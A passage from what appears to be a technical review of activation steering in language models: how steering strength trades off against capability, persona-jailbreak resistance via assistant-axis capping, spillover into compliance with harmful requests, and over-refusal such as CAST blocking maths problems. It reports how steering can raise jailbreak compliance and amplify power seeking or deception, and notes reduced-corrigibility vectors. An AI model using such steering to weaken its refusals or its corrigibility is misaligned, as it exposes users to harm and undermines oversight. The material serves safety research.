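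Some vectors had a larger effect on the other subject than on their own. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the NLP vector reduced political sycophancy more than the political vector did. The share of a gain that carries over therefore depends partly on how easily the model's answers on the new subject can change, not only on how general the vector is.

Raj's transfer test measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the rebuilt vectors stay within the 3-point budget. The main lesson for choosing a strength is that the lowest effective strength can change with the subject. A coefficient that gives a 13-point reduction on one set of questions may give less than one point on another, even if it reduces capabilities by the same amount.

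### When stronger steering stops reducing sycophancy

Much larger coefficients can produce erratic results. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested CAA on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They call a reply sycophantic if it gives that answer and honest if it gives the one the model chose when the user gave no opinion. Any other reply, including a refusal, counts as neither.

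These are Gemma's results on questions about NLP claims, in per cent. A positive coefficient steers towards sycophancy.

| Coefficient | Honest | Sycophantic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | 29.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 |
| −80 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 39.0 | 61.0 | 0 |
| 80 | 38.3 | 51.7 | 10.0 |
| 120 | 13.4 | 86.6 | 0 |
| 180 | 23.2 | 64.6 | 12.2 |

Steering at −80 works as intended, with honest answers increasing by as much as sycophantic ones decrease. At −180, sycophancy is slightly lower, but a fifth of the replies are neither sycophantic nor honest, and there are fewer honest replies than without steering. Judged by the sycophancy rate alone, −180 would therefore look better than −80, even though it is the worse setting. The effect of adding the vector is even less predictable, since sycophancy falls at 80, jumps at 120 and drops back at 180.

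Other models share Gemma's problem. On mathematics questions, the strongest subtraction cut Llama 3.1's sycophantic replies from 40.9% to 15.9%, but honest replies rose only from 38.6% to 43.2%. Most of the drop was offset by a rise in replies that were neither. Steering barely changed Qwen2.5's sycophancy rate on the NLP claims, where it stayed between 73% and 77% at every coefficient reported.

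Chen and colleagues measured how consistently behaviour followed the coefficient with a rank correlation, which is 1 if each increase in the coefficient moves behaviour the intended way. CAA averaged −0.12 over all nine combinations of model and dataset, so there was practically no consistent order. The range of coefficients tested affects this score, because reversals are more common when a test extends far past the point of breakdown than when it stays at low coefficients.

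They propose scaling the activations instead of adding a vector. From 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts, they find the 100 or 150 directions along which the differences between the two vary most. While the model runs, they subtract a fixed average from each activation and split the result into the part that lies along these directions and the remainder. They multiply the first part by β² and the remainder by β, then add the average back. A β of 1 changes nothing, and a β of 1.5 multiplies the two parts by 2.25 and 1.5.

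This method raised the average rank correlation to 0.92. The largest reduction in sycophancy averaged 15.4 points and the largest increase 14.5, compared with 13.2 and 11.4 for CAA. The method therefore improved consistency much more than it improved the size of the effect.

The result is also sensitive to the exact formula. Changing the exponent on β from 2 to 1.5 lowered the correlation to 0.32, and no other combination of powers exceeded 0.48. A method that depends this much on one exponent may not work as well on other models or datasets. These results also don't establish a usable steering window, because even the mathematics questions test whether the model resists a wrong suggestion, not how well it solves problems in general.

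### Persona vectors and the 50-behaviour study

In November 2025, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* applied a version of the persona-vector method to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, it used five prompts that encourage the behaviour, five that discourage it or are neutral, and 20 questions per prompt.

The study steered at layer 15 for every behaviour, though it notes that other layers might work better for some. Raj's procedure selected layer 16 for sycophancy and layer 13 for hallucination in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

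The 50 behaviours fall into five groups:

- formatting and style, such as capital letters or double spacing
- recognisable characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate
- personality traits, such as extraversion
- misaligned behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking
- public figures, such as Marie Curie

The researchers tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance. Trait expression generally peaked at low to moderate coefficients. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest coefficients. The theory that weak steering does little damage may still hold below a coefficient of 1, the lowest tested.

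Formatting and style had the widest range. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, kept getting stronger as steering increased, while most of the others weakened. Personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked at lower scores than formatting and the recognisable characters, and faded earlier. Steering towards public figures worked worst, and the answers also deteriorated early.

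A separate comparison of average trait scores in the same study ranks the groups differently. Personality traits score 90.8, misaligned behaviour 71.3, recognisable characters 67.1 and public figures 51.4. The paper does not reconcile the two rankings. Public figures are hard to steer towards in both, probably because a vector can change a model's manner more easily than it can supply facts about someone's life. The evidence that misaligned traits have an unusually wide or narrow range is much weaker.

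None of these ranges can be treated as usable, because the study ran no capability benchmarks and the steered answers were poor on average. They scored 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for answers from models told to adopt the persona. An answer could therefore get a high trait score while barely addressing the question.

With the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, and answer quality collapsed at higher coefficients too. The researchers recommend collecting more examples, since averaging over them reduces noise. But the average difference in activations also shrank as examples were added. If the researchers did not rescale the vectors, part of the apparently wider range of usable coefficients may come from shorter vectors needing a larger coefficient for the same effect. Across the 50 behaviours, the size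 of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.05).

The study's most serious limitation for safety work is that it tested only positive coefficients. It shows that making Llama 3.1 hallucinate or seek power is fairly easy, which matters for misuse, but it doesn't show how far a negative coefficient could reduce those traits.

Raj provides some evidence on suppressing hallucination, using CAA vectors rather than persona vectors. He tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on 150 TruthfulQA questions that he had not used to select them. Steering away from hallucination improved the behaviour score by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5 it worsened the score by 1.8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gains are useful, but the same settings lowered accuracy on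 GSM8K.

### Capping movement along the assistant axis

An operator can try to keep the model close to its normal character instead of finding a vector for each unwanted trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations when it fully took on a role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it responds in its default manner, minus its average activation across these roles. A high value along this axis means the model is behaving like its usual self.

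Position on this axis correlates only moderately with harmful behaviour (0.39 to 0.52). The further a role had moved Qwen from its default character, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn. The role itself also matters, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the default.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near their default character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

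Lu and colleagues first added a multiple of the axis to every token, as in ordinary steering. This substantially reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. The model usually still engaged with the request but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. This is encouraging because steering with the refusal directions caused a lot of over-refusal.

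To avoid pushing a model that is already in its default character, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which sets a floor under the position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the floor. If τ is 10, an activation at 7 moves up to 10 and one at 12 stays where it is. Adding 3v to every activation would instead move them to 10 and 15. Capping also differs from clamping a feature, which would pull the activation at 12 down to 10.

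The size of the push therefore depends on how far the model has drifted, and the operator chooses a floor instead of a coefficient. Lu and colleagues measured the positions of 912,000 answers along the axis, some given as the default assistant and others in a role, and tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. It is close to the default assistant's average position, so many ordinary activations probably fall slightly below it and receive a small push.

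Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings covered eight of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks:

- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions
- MMLU Pro
- GSM8K
- EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence

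Some settings even raised individual scores slightly. This is one of the best trade-offs reported for any safety target, and it was measured on larger models than most other evidence on steering strength.

Without steering, the jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose their settings by adding up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. A rule like Raj's, which is based on the worst benchmark, is stricter. The reported scores also appear to come from the same tests used to choose the settings, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

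To check the settings in longer conversations, the researchers replayed several with the cap in place. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user said their family was worried. With the cap, it responded more cautiously. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are individual examples, but the original harmful responses occurred without a jailbreak.

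The cap could also restrict legitimate uses, because requests for a particular authorial voice also move a model away from its default character. None of the four benchmarks tests creative writing or measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in another language lie below the English floor, the cap pushes them up in ordinary conversation. If they lie well above it, the model can drift some distance before the cap takes effect.

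### Suppressing a trait and amplifying it

Positive and negative coefficients often have different effects on behaviour, and in the original CAA study they also differed in how much they harmed capabilities. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the correct MMLU answer when steered with each of their seven vectors. The changes here are in percentage points.

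| Behaviour | Subtracting the vector | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | −2 | −1 |
| Corrigibility | −4 | +1 |
| Hallucination | −6 | +1 |
| Myopic reward | −2 | +2 |
| Survival instinct | −4 | +2 |
| Sycophancy | −5 | +1 |
| Refusal | +1 | −4 |

For hallucination, sycophancy and refusal, steering in the safer direction lowered the model's score more than steering the other way. Making the model less corrigible also lowered its score, by 4 points, so the drop isn't a general effect of making a model safer. The test had only 570 questions, so the smallest differences are weak evidence. A study that measured only the effect of adding a sycophancy vector, and assumed that subtracting it had the same effect, would have missed the loss entirely.

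Steering sometimes suppresses a trait more effectively than it amplifies it. In Raj's experiment with separate NLP and political vectors, steering away from sycophancy gave an average gain of about 7 points on the vector's own subject, while steering towards it gave about 1 point. On the other subject, the average gains were 3.6 and 0.9 points. One likely reason is that models that already tend to agree with the user have little room to become more sycophantic on two-option questions. For hallucination on TruthfulQA, the average gains were similar in both directions, at 4.2 points for suppression and 4.6 for amplification.

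The effect of steering along the assistant axis also depends on how often the model gives harmful answers before steering. Steering towards the default character greatly reduced the success of persona jailbreaks, while steering away increased it only slightly, because most of the attacks already worked. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions, so steering towards the default character had little harmful behaviour to suppress.

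This evidence supports measuring separate windows for positive and negative coefficients, but it doesn't establish a general rule about which is wider. For most persona traits, the measurements cover only amplification. To reduce a trait, an operator needs to test negative coefficients on prompts that elicit it, because even a well-chosen vector may show almost no benefit on ordinary prompts.

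## Costs that standard benchmarks miss

A steering setting can reduce an unwanted trait, keep capability loss within the set limit and still make the model worse in ways that nobody measured. The damage may appear in longer answers, in another safety behaviour or on a minority of inputs.

### Abilities outside the budget

Raj tested the settings that his procedure had selected under the 3-point budget on two benchmarks that were not used in the selection. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss the budget allows on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag.

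The average is more reliable than the individual results. With only 64 questions, each answer counts for 1.6 points, and if steering flips a fifth of the answers, the margin of error on the change is about 11 points. Only 14 of the 56 cases have a confidence interval entirely below zero. Averaging over the cases removes only some of this noise, because every case uses the same 64 questions.

GSM8K problems take several steps, and one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so small losses in accuracy at each step add up. To use invented figures, suppose a problem takes six steps and the unsteered model gets each one right 98% of the time. It then solves 89% of such problems. If steering lowers the success rate per step to 96%, the model solves only 78%. This is a drop of just over ten points, compared with two points on questions that need only one step.

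The other test was perplexity on WikiText-2, which rose by 6.63% on average. The increase closely followed the relative strength η, with a rank correlation of 0.819 across all cases. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1. The loss on GSM8K followed η less closely (0.572), perhaps because 64 questions give a noisy measurement. Measuring perplexity takes 32,768 tokens per model and requires no written answers or judge, so it is a quick way to get an early warning that a setting is too strong. Like KL divergence, though, it can't replace a test of accuracy.

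Ding and colleagues found losses that did not show up in MMLU scores. They measured four multiple-choice benchmarks while steering Llama 2 13B Chat towards eight behaviours, one at a time. One of their methods computes steering vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Steering with this method raised MMLU accuracy by 0.4 points on average, but lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on RACE (reading comprehension), 4.0 on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 3.1 on GLUE (a collection of language tasks). With CAA vectors, no benchmark fell by more than 0.4 points.

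### From two options to written answers

Raj also had the models write free-form answers at the same settings, to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, with no information about which model or setting had produced it. These are the average scores over the four models.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
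|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed in the intended order. Steering meant to increase refusal slightly reduced it, and steering meant to reduce hallucination slightly increased it. With so few prompts, these two reversals may be due to chance, but neither result shows the intended improvement. On TruthfulQA, where the models chose between two answers, the same settings had reduced hallucination in three of the four models. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so they are better evidence of the direction of a change than of its size.

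A two-option score ignores everything the model might write apart from the two answers. Suppose the unsteered model gives a probability of 0.60 to the refusal, 0.20 to the compliant answer and 0.20 to all other text. Its refusal score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. If steering changes the three probabilities to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, the score rises to 0.90, even though the model would now probably write neither answer.

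A two-option test also ends after a single choice. When the model writes freely, steering affects every token, and each token becomes part of the text the model continues, so a small disturbance can build up over a long answer. Written answers can mix behaviours that a two-option test presents as alternatives. In one of Raj's examples, chosen for its contrast, Llama 3.1 was steered away from refusal. It declined to explain how to avoid paying taxes, then listed several ways to reduce them.

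Raj reran answers that reached his first length limit, this time allowing 4,096 tokens, and 12 of them still did not finish. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when he steered it away from refusal and five when he steered it towards hallucination. Both are the less safe direction, so this is not evidence that steering for safety causes endless answers. However, Llama 3.1 left between a fifth and a third of its answers unfinished in these two conditions, even with settings chosen under a 3-point budget. Raj removed every prompt with an unfinished answer from the comparison, so the judge never scored these answers.

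### Answers to harmful requests

Steering for one purpose can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026) tested this with CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and openness, none chosen for a connection with refusal. They steered six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They presented the requests both plainly and with two simple kinds of attack prompt.

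The table compares the largest change in MMLU accuracy, measured for three of the nine vectors, with the average change in compliance over all vectors and multipliers. All figures are absolute changes in percentage points.

| Model | Largest MMLU change | Compliance, plain requests | Compliance, first attack | Compliance, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
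| Llama 2 7B | 8.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.5 | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Some vectors changed compliance much more than the averages suggest. Across the study, steering raised compliance by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. Most of the large changes occurred with attack prompts, while changes on plain requests were typically below 15 points. One exception was Qwen2.5 14B, whose compliance with plain requests rose from 4% to 42% when it was steered towards self-awareness.

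Li and colleagues say that scores on MMLU and TriviaQA (a test of factual recall) typically changed by less than 5%, and conclude that steering preserved the models' general capabilities. Their evidence is uneven. Llama 2 lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points on MMLU at every steered setting they report, which would exceed a 3-point budget. Gemma's score never changed, but it was only 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it could not have revealed a loss. Qwen2.5 7B gained 12 points at one setting, and without steering it scored 20 points below the much smaller 3B model. Its MMLU score therefore probably depended on something besides knowledge, such as the format of its answers.

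The two largest models give the best evidence of harm that MMLU misses. Qwen2.5 32B's MMLU accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 points, while its compliance under attack changed by an average of 13 to 18 points.

Steering a model away from an undesirable trait could make it more compliant with harmful requests. Models complied with fewer harmful requests when steered towards hostility to LGBTQ rights or towards coordination with other AI systems, and steering away from either trait had roughly the opposite effect. Steering towards sycophancy, by contrast, generally raised compliance, so steering against it should usually make attacks less successful. That may also increase over-refusal, since the vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights lowered compliance with harmful requests but sharply increased refusals of harmless ones in the Qwen models.

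### How much overlap with refusal explains

Li and colleagues trace these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. For each vector, they calculated the cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the rate at which compliance changed with the multiplier. With the first kind of attack prompt, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in this rate in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed towards refusal reduced compliance, and those that pointed away increased it. In the sixth model, Qwen2.5 3B, similarity explained only 2%.

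Each of these figures is based on only nine vectors, and the effect was clearest under the first attack. For plain requests, similarity explained between 61% and 92% of the variation, this time including the smallest model. In the Qwen family, the effect of a given similarity also grew with model size. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, but they compare multipliers rather than relative strengths. Some of the increase may therefore come from the larger models having vectors that are longer relative to their activations.

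One experiment tested whether steering vectors change compliance because they overlap with the refusal direction. Removing the overlapping part of each vector before adding it reduced the average change in compliance by 11% in Qwen2.5 3B and by 15% to 25% in the other models. In Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, the average change under one attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

The overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but removing it leaves most of the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because refusal depends on several directions, of which they removed only one, or because later layers recreate the refusal component after the altered vector enters the model. Either way, an operator would still have to test the altered vector on harmful requests.

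The angle between two vectors is also a poor guide to other side effects. In Raj's tests of how steering one behaviour changes others, the rank correlation between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of steering with one on the other's behaviour was only 0.290. When he ignored the signs, it was 0.042, which could easily be due to chance. Similarity therefore weakly predicts the direction of a side effect but barely predicts its size.

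### Spillover into other safety behaviours

The off-target effects that Anthropic found when it steered against social bias also occur with other targets and methods. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Only two of their three goals, reducing bias and reducing hallucination, aim at safer behaviour; the third was to remove refusal.

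Steering shifted reasoning scores by less than 2 points on average, whichever behaviour it targeted. Scores changed most on tests of moral judgements and political views, and on tests of social behaviours such as sycophancy, favouring a particular brand and trying to prolong a conversation. These scores shifted by more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other models. A limit on side effects based on reasoning benchmarks would therefore have missed the largest ones.

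Some of these effects have no obvious connection with the behaviour being steered. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more with left-leaning statements, by up to 28 points, and Llama agree more with right-leaning ones, by up to 25. When Siu and colleagues tried to stop Llama contradicting the text it was given, it also became more biased, more willing to answer harmful requests, and less accurate on moral questions. This happened even when they steered only selected inputs.

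Steering methods that improve the target behaviour by similar amounts can have different side effects. In Llama, CAA and PCA vectors both raised accuracy on factual questions by about half, though only to about 11% on the validation questions. The PCA vector also made the model less likely to contradict a supplied text, while the CAA vector made it more likely to. The two methods would have seemed about equally good if compared only on the factual questions.

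Spillover also depends on how the operator chooses the steering strength. When Siu and colleagues dropped their limit on KL divergence and chose the most effective setting, the total change in other behaviours often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination. Spillover was still substantial with the limit in place.

Part of the measured spillover is noise. Each test of social behaviour has only about 110 prompts, so if steering changes a tenth of the answers, the margin of error is about 6 points. Siu and colleagues square each change before averaging, so random rises and falls add up instead of cancelling. Noise is less likely to explain the moral and political results, which use 750 questions each. Siu and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens, so they would miss problems that develop over a long answer.

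### Prompts that differ from the test

A setting may also work only with prompts like those used to choose it. Ding and colleagues kept each vector and coefficient fixed and changed the prompt by giving the model a role, replacing the answer labels A and B with 1 and 2, or encoding the question. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer with CAA steering at α = 1. Guessing between the two answers would give about 0.50.

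| Model | Unsteered, original prompt | Steered, original prompt | Steered, with a role | Steered, new labels | Steered, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The role and the new labels had little effect on the Llama models' scores or even raised them. In Qwen, either change alone brought the steered score just below the unsteered score on the original prompt, even though replacing a letter with a number doesn't change the question.

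With encoded questions, all four models scored close to 0.50. Ding and colleagues treat this as a failure of steering, but models of this size may not understand an encoded question and would then guess with or without steering. The comparison doesn't include unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The pass mark for robustness has a related weakness. A setting passes if it keeps at least 80% of its original score under the prompt change that lowers it most. Only Gemma's CAA setting passes, falling from 0.58 to 0.48 and so keeping 83%. But a model that guesses still scores about 0.50, so any setting with an original score below 0.625 would pass even if the model started guessing. Gemma passes because steering had already left it with a low score. Measuring the difference between the steered and unsteered models under each changed prompt would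 be more informative.

All four CAA settings met Ding and colleagues' capability limit, an average loss of at most 2 points, but none met their requirements for behaviour on the original prompts, which include a score of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15. In this experiment, passing the capability test was therefore very weak evidence that a setting was useful.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

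Steering can also make behaviour worse on some inputs while improving it on average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a vector's effect varies greatly between inputs, and that it is reversed on some of them even when the average effect is as intended. Suppose steering raises the probability of refusal by 0.20 on 80 harmful requests and lowers it by 0.20 on another 20. The average gain is 0.12, but the model has become more likely to answer a fifth of the requests.

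Variances reported by Ding and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards refusal could realistically make it more likely to comply with some questions. They describe the measure in two ways, but their figures fit only one, the variance of the change in probability. When they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards refusal with CAA, the average gain was 0.12 and the variance was 0.05, a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 30% of the questions would have moved towards compliance. The actual share could be quite different, because a few very large gains would produce the same variance.

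The PCA vector in the same model is a clearer case. It lowered the average probability of refusal by only 0.05, but the changes had a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.50. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, large rises and falls must have mostly cancelled out. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that the vector did almost nothing.

The operator can count the inputs whose scores moved the wrong way without further testing, because the scores for each question are already available. Reading those inputs is also worthwhile in safety work, because twenty failures on the same kind of dangerous request would be unacceptable even where twenty unrelated failures may be tolerable.

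### A minimum set of checks

Before accepting a setting that has met its capability budget, an operator should fix the layer and coefficient, set a limit for each of these checks, and run them on both the steered and the unsteered model:

- Test a task with several written steps, such as GSM8K. If steering flips 10% of the answers, about 450 questions bring the margin of error down to 3 points.
- Measure perplexity on ordinary text, preferably of the kind the model will handle in use.
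- Have the model write full answers on the target behaviour, count those that never end or make no sense, and have people check a sample of the judge's scores.
- Test harmful and harmless requests whatever the target is, and include known attack prompts among the harmful ones.
- Measure the other safety behaviours that matter for the intended use, including moral and political questions if users are likely to ask them.
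- Repeat the behavioural test with different answer labels, system prompts and languages.
- Report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way and how far they moved.

If time is short, the written task and the harmful requests should come first, because they showed some of the largest losses in settings that looked acceptable on multiple-choice benchmarks. A setting that causes no losses and has an independent 95% chance of passing each check will pass all seven only about 70% of the time. So a failed check is a reason to collect more data on that possible loss, but not to repeat the same small test until the setting passes.

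## Interventions that lower the cost at a given strength

If the range of usable steering strengths is empty or too narrow, an operator can look for a better layer or a cleaner vector. It may also help to replace plain addition, which pushes every input equally hard. Alternatives include steering only suspicious inputs, moving each activation only as far as needed, rotating activations without lengthening them, or making the push depend on directions in which harmless inputs produce little activation.

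Any method that steers selectively depends on a detector of some kind. If steering at strength α produces a gain g(α) and a loss c(α), the averages become

gain = d × g(α), loss = f × c(α)

where d is the share of inputs needing steering that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless inputs on which it fires by mistake. Take the earlier toy figures, a gain of 0.10α and a loss of 0.01α². At α = 3, plain steering gains 0.30 and costs 9 points of accuracy. With d = 90% and f = 5%, the gain is 0.27 and the average loss only 0.45 points, so the window looks much wider. But the harmless inputs that set off the detector still lose 9 points, and if they all concern one subject, that subject bears the entire loss.

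### Steering only when a detector fires

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, apply this idea to social bias. They train a classifier on activations from one middle layer, read at the last token of the question:

ŷ = σ(w·h + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. ŷ is the estimated probability that the model is about to give an unbiased answer. The method adds a steering vector v to the activation only if ŷ is below 0.5. The vector comes from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts whose context leaves the answer open. In each pair, one prompt ends in the "unknown" answer and the other in the stereotyped one.

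The researchers also ran the vector without the detector, which shows what the detector adds. These BBQ results cover four of their six models. The bias score is for open questions, and zero means no bias.

| Model | Accuracy: unsteered | Accuracy: every input steered | Accuracy: with detector | Bias: unsteered | Bias: every input steered | Bias: with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
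| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 | 13.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The other two models are versions of Vicuna. The paper gives identical results for both without the detector, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

Steering every input and steering only selected inputs both remove most of the bias, so their accuracy can be compared at roughly equal effect. In Llama 3 8B, steering every input lowered accuracy by 9 points, while steering selected inputs raised it by 19. The likely reason is that the vector pushes the model towards answering "unknown" even when the context gives the answer.

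However, BBQ was an unusually easy test for the detector, because Li and colleagues built its training data from all 58,492 BBQ questions, keeping a fifth for validation. Results on UNQOVER, a separate bias benchmark, are better evidence that the method works on other benchmarks. Accuracy there rose in all six models, from 21% to 58% in Llama 3 8B, but the paper doesn't report UNQOVER results for the vector without the detector.

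The capability results have a similar problem. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points in any model, but the detector's training data included 10,266 MMLU questions, all labelled as unbiased. That is about how many of the 14,042 questions in the accuracy test have an answer other than D, so the detector may have learned not to flag the test questions. ARC and OpenBookQA were not in the training data, and no score on them fell by more than 0.2 points, but both are short multiple-choice tests. The paper doesn't report MMLU accuracy without the detector, so it's unclear how much loss the detector prevented.

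A detector also has to recognise the kind of bias that comes up in use. In Llama 2 13B, detectors trained on a single BBQ category usually classified fewer than 80% of examples from other categories correctly. Training on all categories together raised this to about 90%. The lower figure is therefore the better guide for forms of bias that BBQ doesn't cover.

Detector errors can be much more damaging than these averages suggest. CAST steers a model towards refusal only when an input's activations are similar enough to those typical of malicious prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AlphaSteer* on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The three models solved between 79% and 96% of GSM8K problems without steering, but none with CAST. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the detector classifying mathematics problems as malicious, which made the models refuse them.

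A test of over-refusal would not have caught the failure. The share of XSTest's safe prompts that the same three models answered fell by at most 6 points. XSTest checks whether alarming words wrongly trigger a detector, and the mathematics problems contain no such words. Sheng and colleagues tested CAST as a competitor to their own method, and a better-tuned threshold might have avoided the problem. Even so, an operator should count how often a detector fires on every kind of harmless input the model will receive, including inputs that look nothing like harmful requests.

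An operator could also make mistaken steering less harmful by training the model beforehand to give the same answers to harmless requests with and without the steering vector, although this would mean retraining the model.

### Moving an activation only as far as a threshold

A method can check each token's position along the steering direction and move only the tokens that fall short, rather than deciding once per request. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026, later revised) compares two such methods with plain addition, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B.

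The researchers used a malicious system prompt to make the model dishonest, or dismissive towards people in distress. Steering had to restore honesty or compassion with that prompt still in place. To find a steering direction, they had the model answer the same questions under good and malicious system prompts, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations. The classifier provides a unit vector u, which is the direction, and a boundary m, the position at which it assigns both labels equal probability.

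A token's position is ρ = h·u. The three methods change it as follows:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coeff (SwFC) is plain addition. It moves every token by α times the gap between the average good and average bad positions.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves any token with ρ < m to a fixed target, μ + αs, where μ is the average position of good responses and s is their standard deviation.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves any token with ρ < m by 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1, this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

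SwFC, StTP and StMP treat a token near the boundary differently. Suppose, for illustration, that dishonest responses have an average position of −3, honest ones average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 0. The example uses the coefficients the study chose for honesty, which are 4 for SwFC, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP.

| Token | Starting position | After SwFC | After StTP | After StMP |
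|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dishonest | −3 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Just below the boundary | −0.1 | 23.9 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Typical honest | 3 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

All three methods move the dishonest token to the same place. SwFC also pushes the honest token far beyond any normal honest response, while the other two do not move it. StTP and StMP differ for the token just below the boundary, which StTP moves by 21.1 and StMP by only 0.8. StMP's push shrinks to zero as a token approaches the boundary, as it does in activation capping, whereas StTP's push jumps from zero to its full size at the boundary.

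### Results for honesty and compassion

An AI judge scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. The revised results are for Llama 3.3 70B, with each method at its chosen setting and steering applied to every token of the prompt and answer.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
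| Malicious prompt with SwFC | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt with StTP | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt with StMP | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

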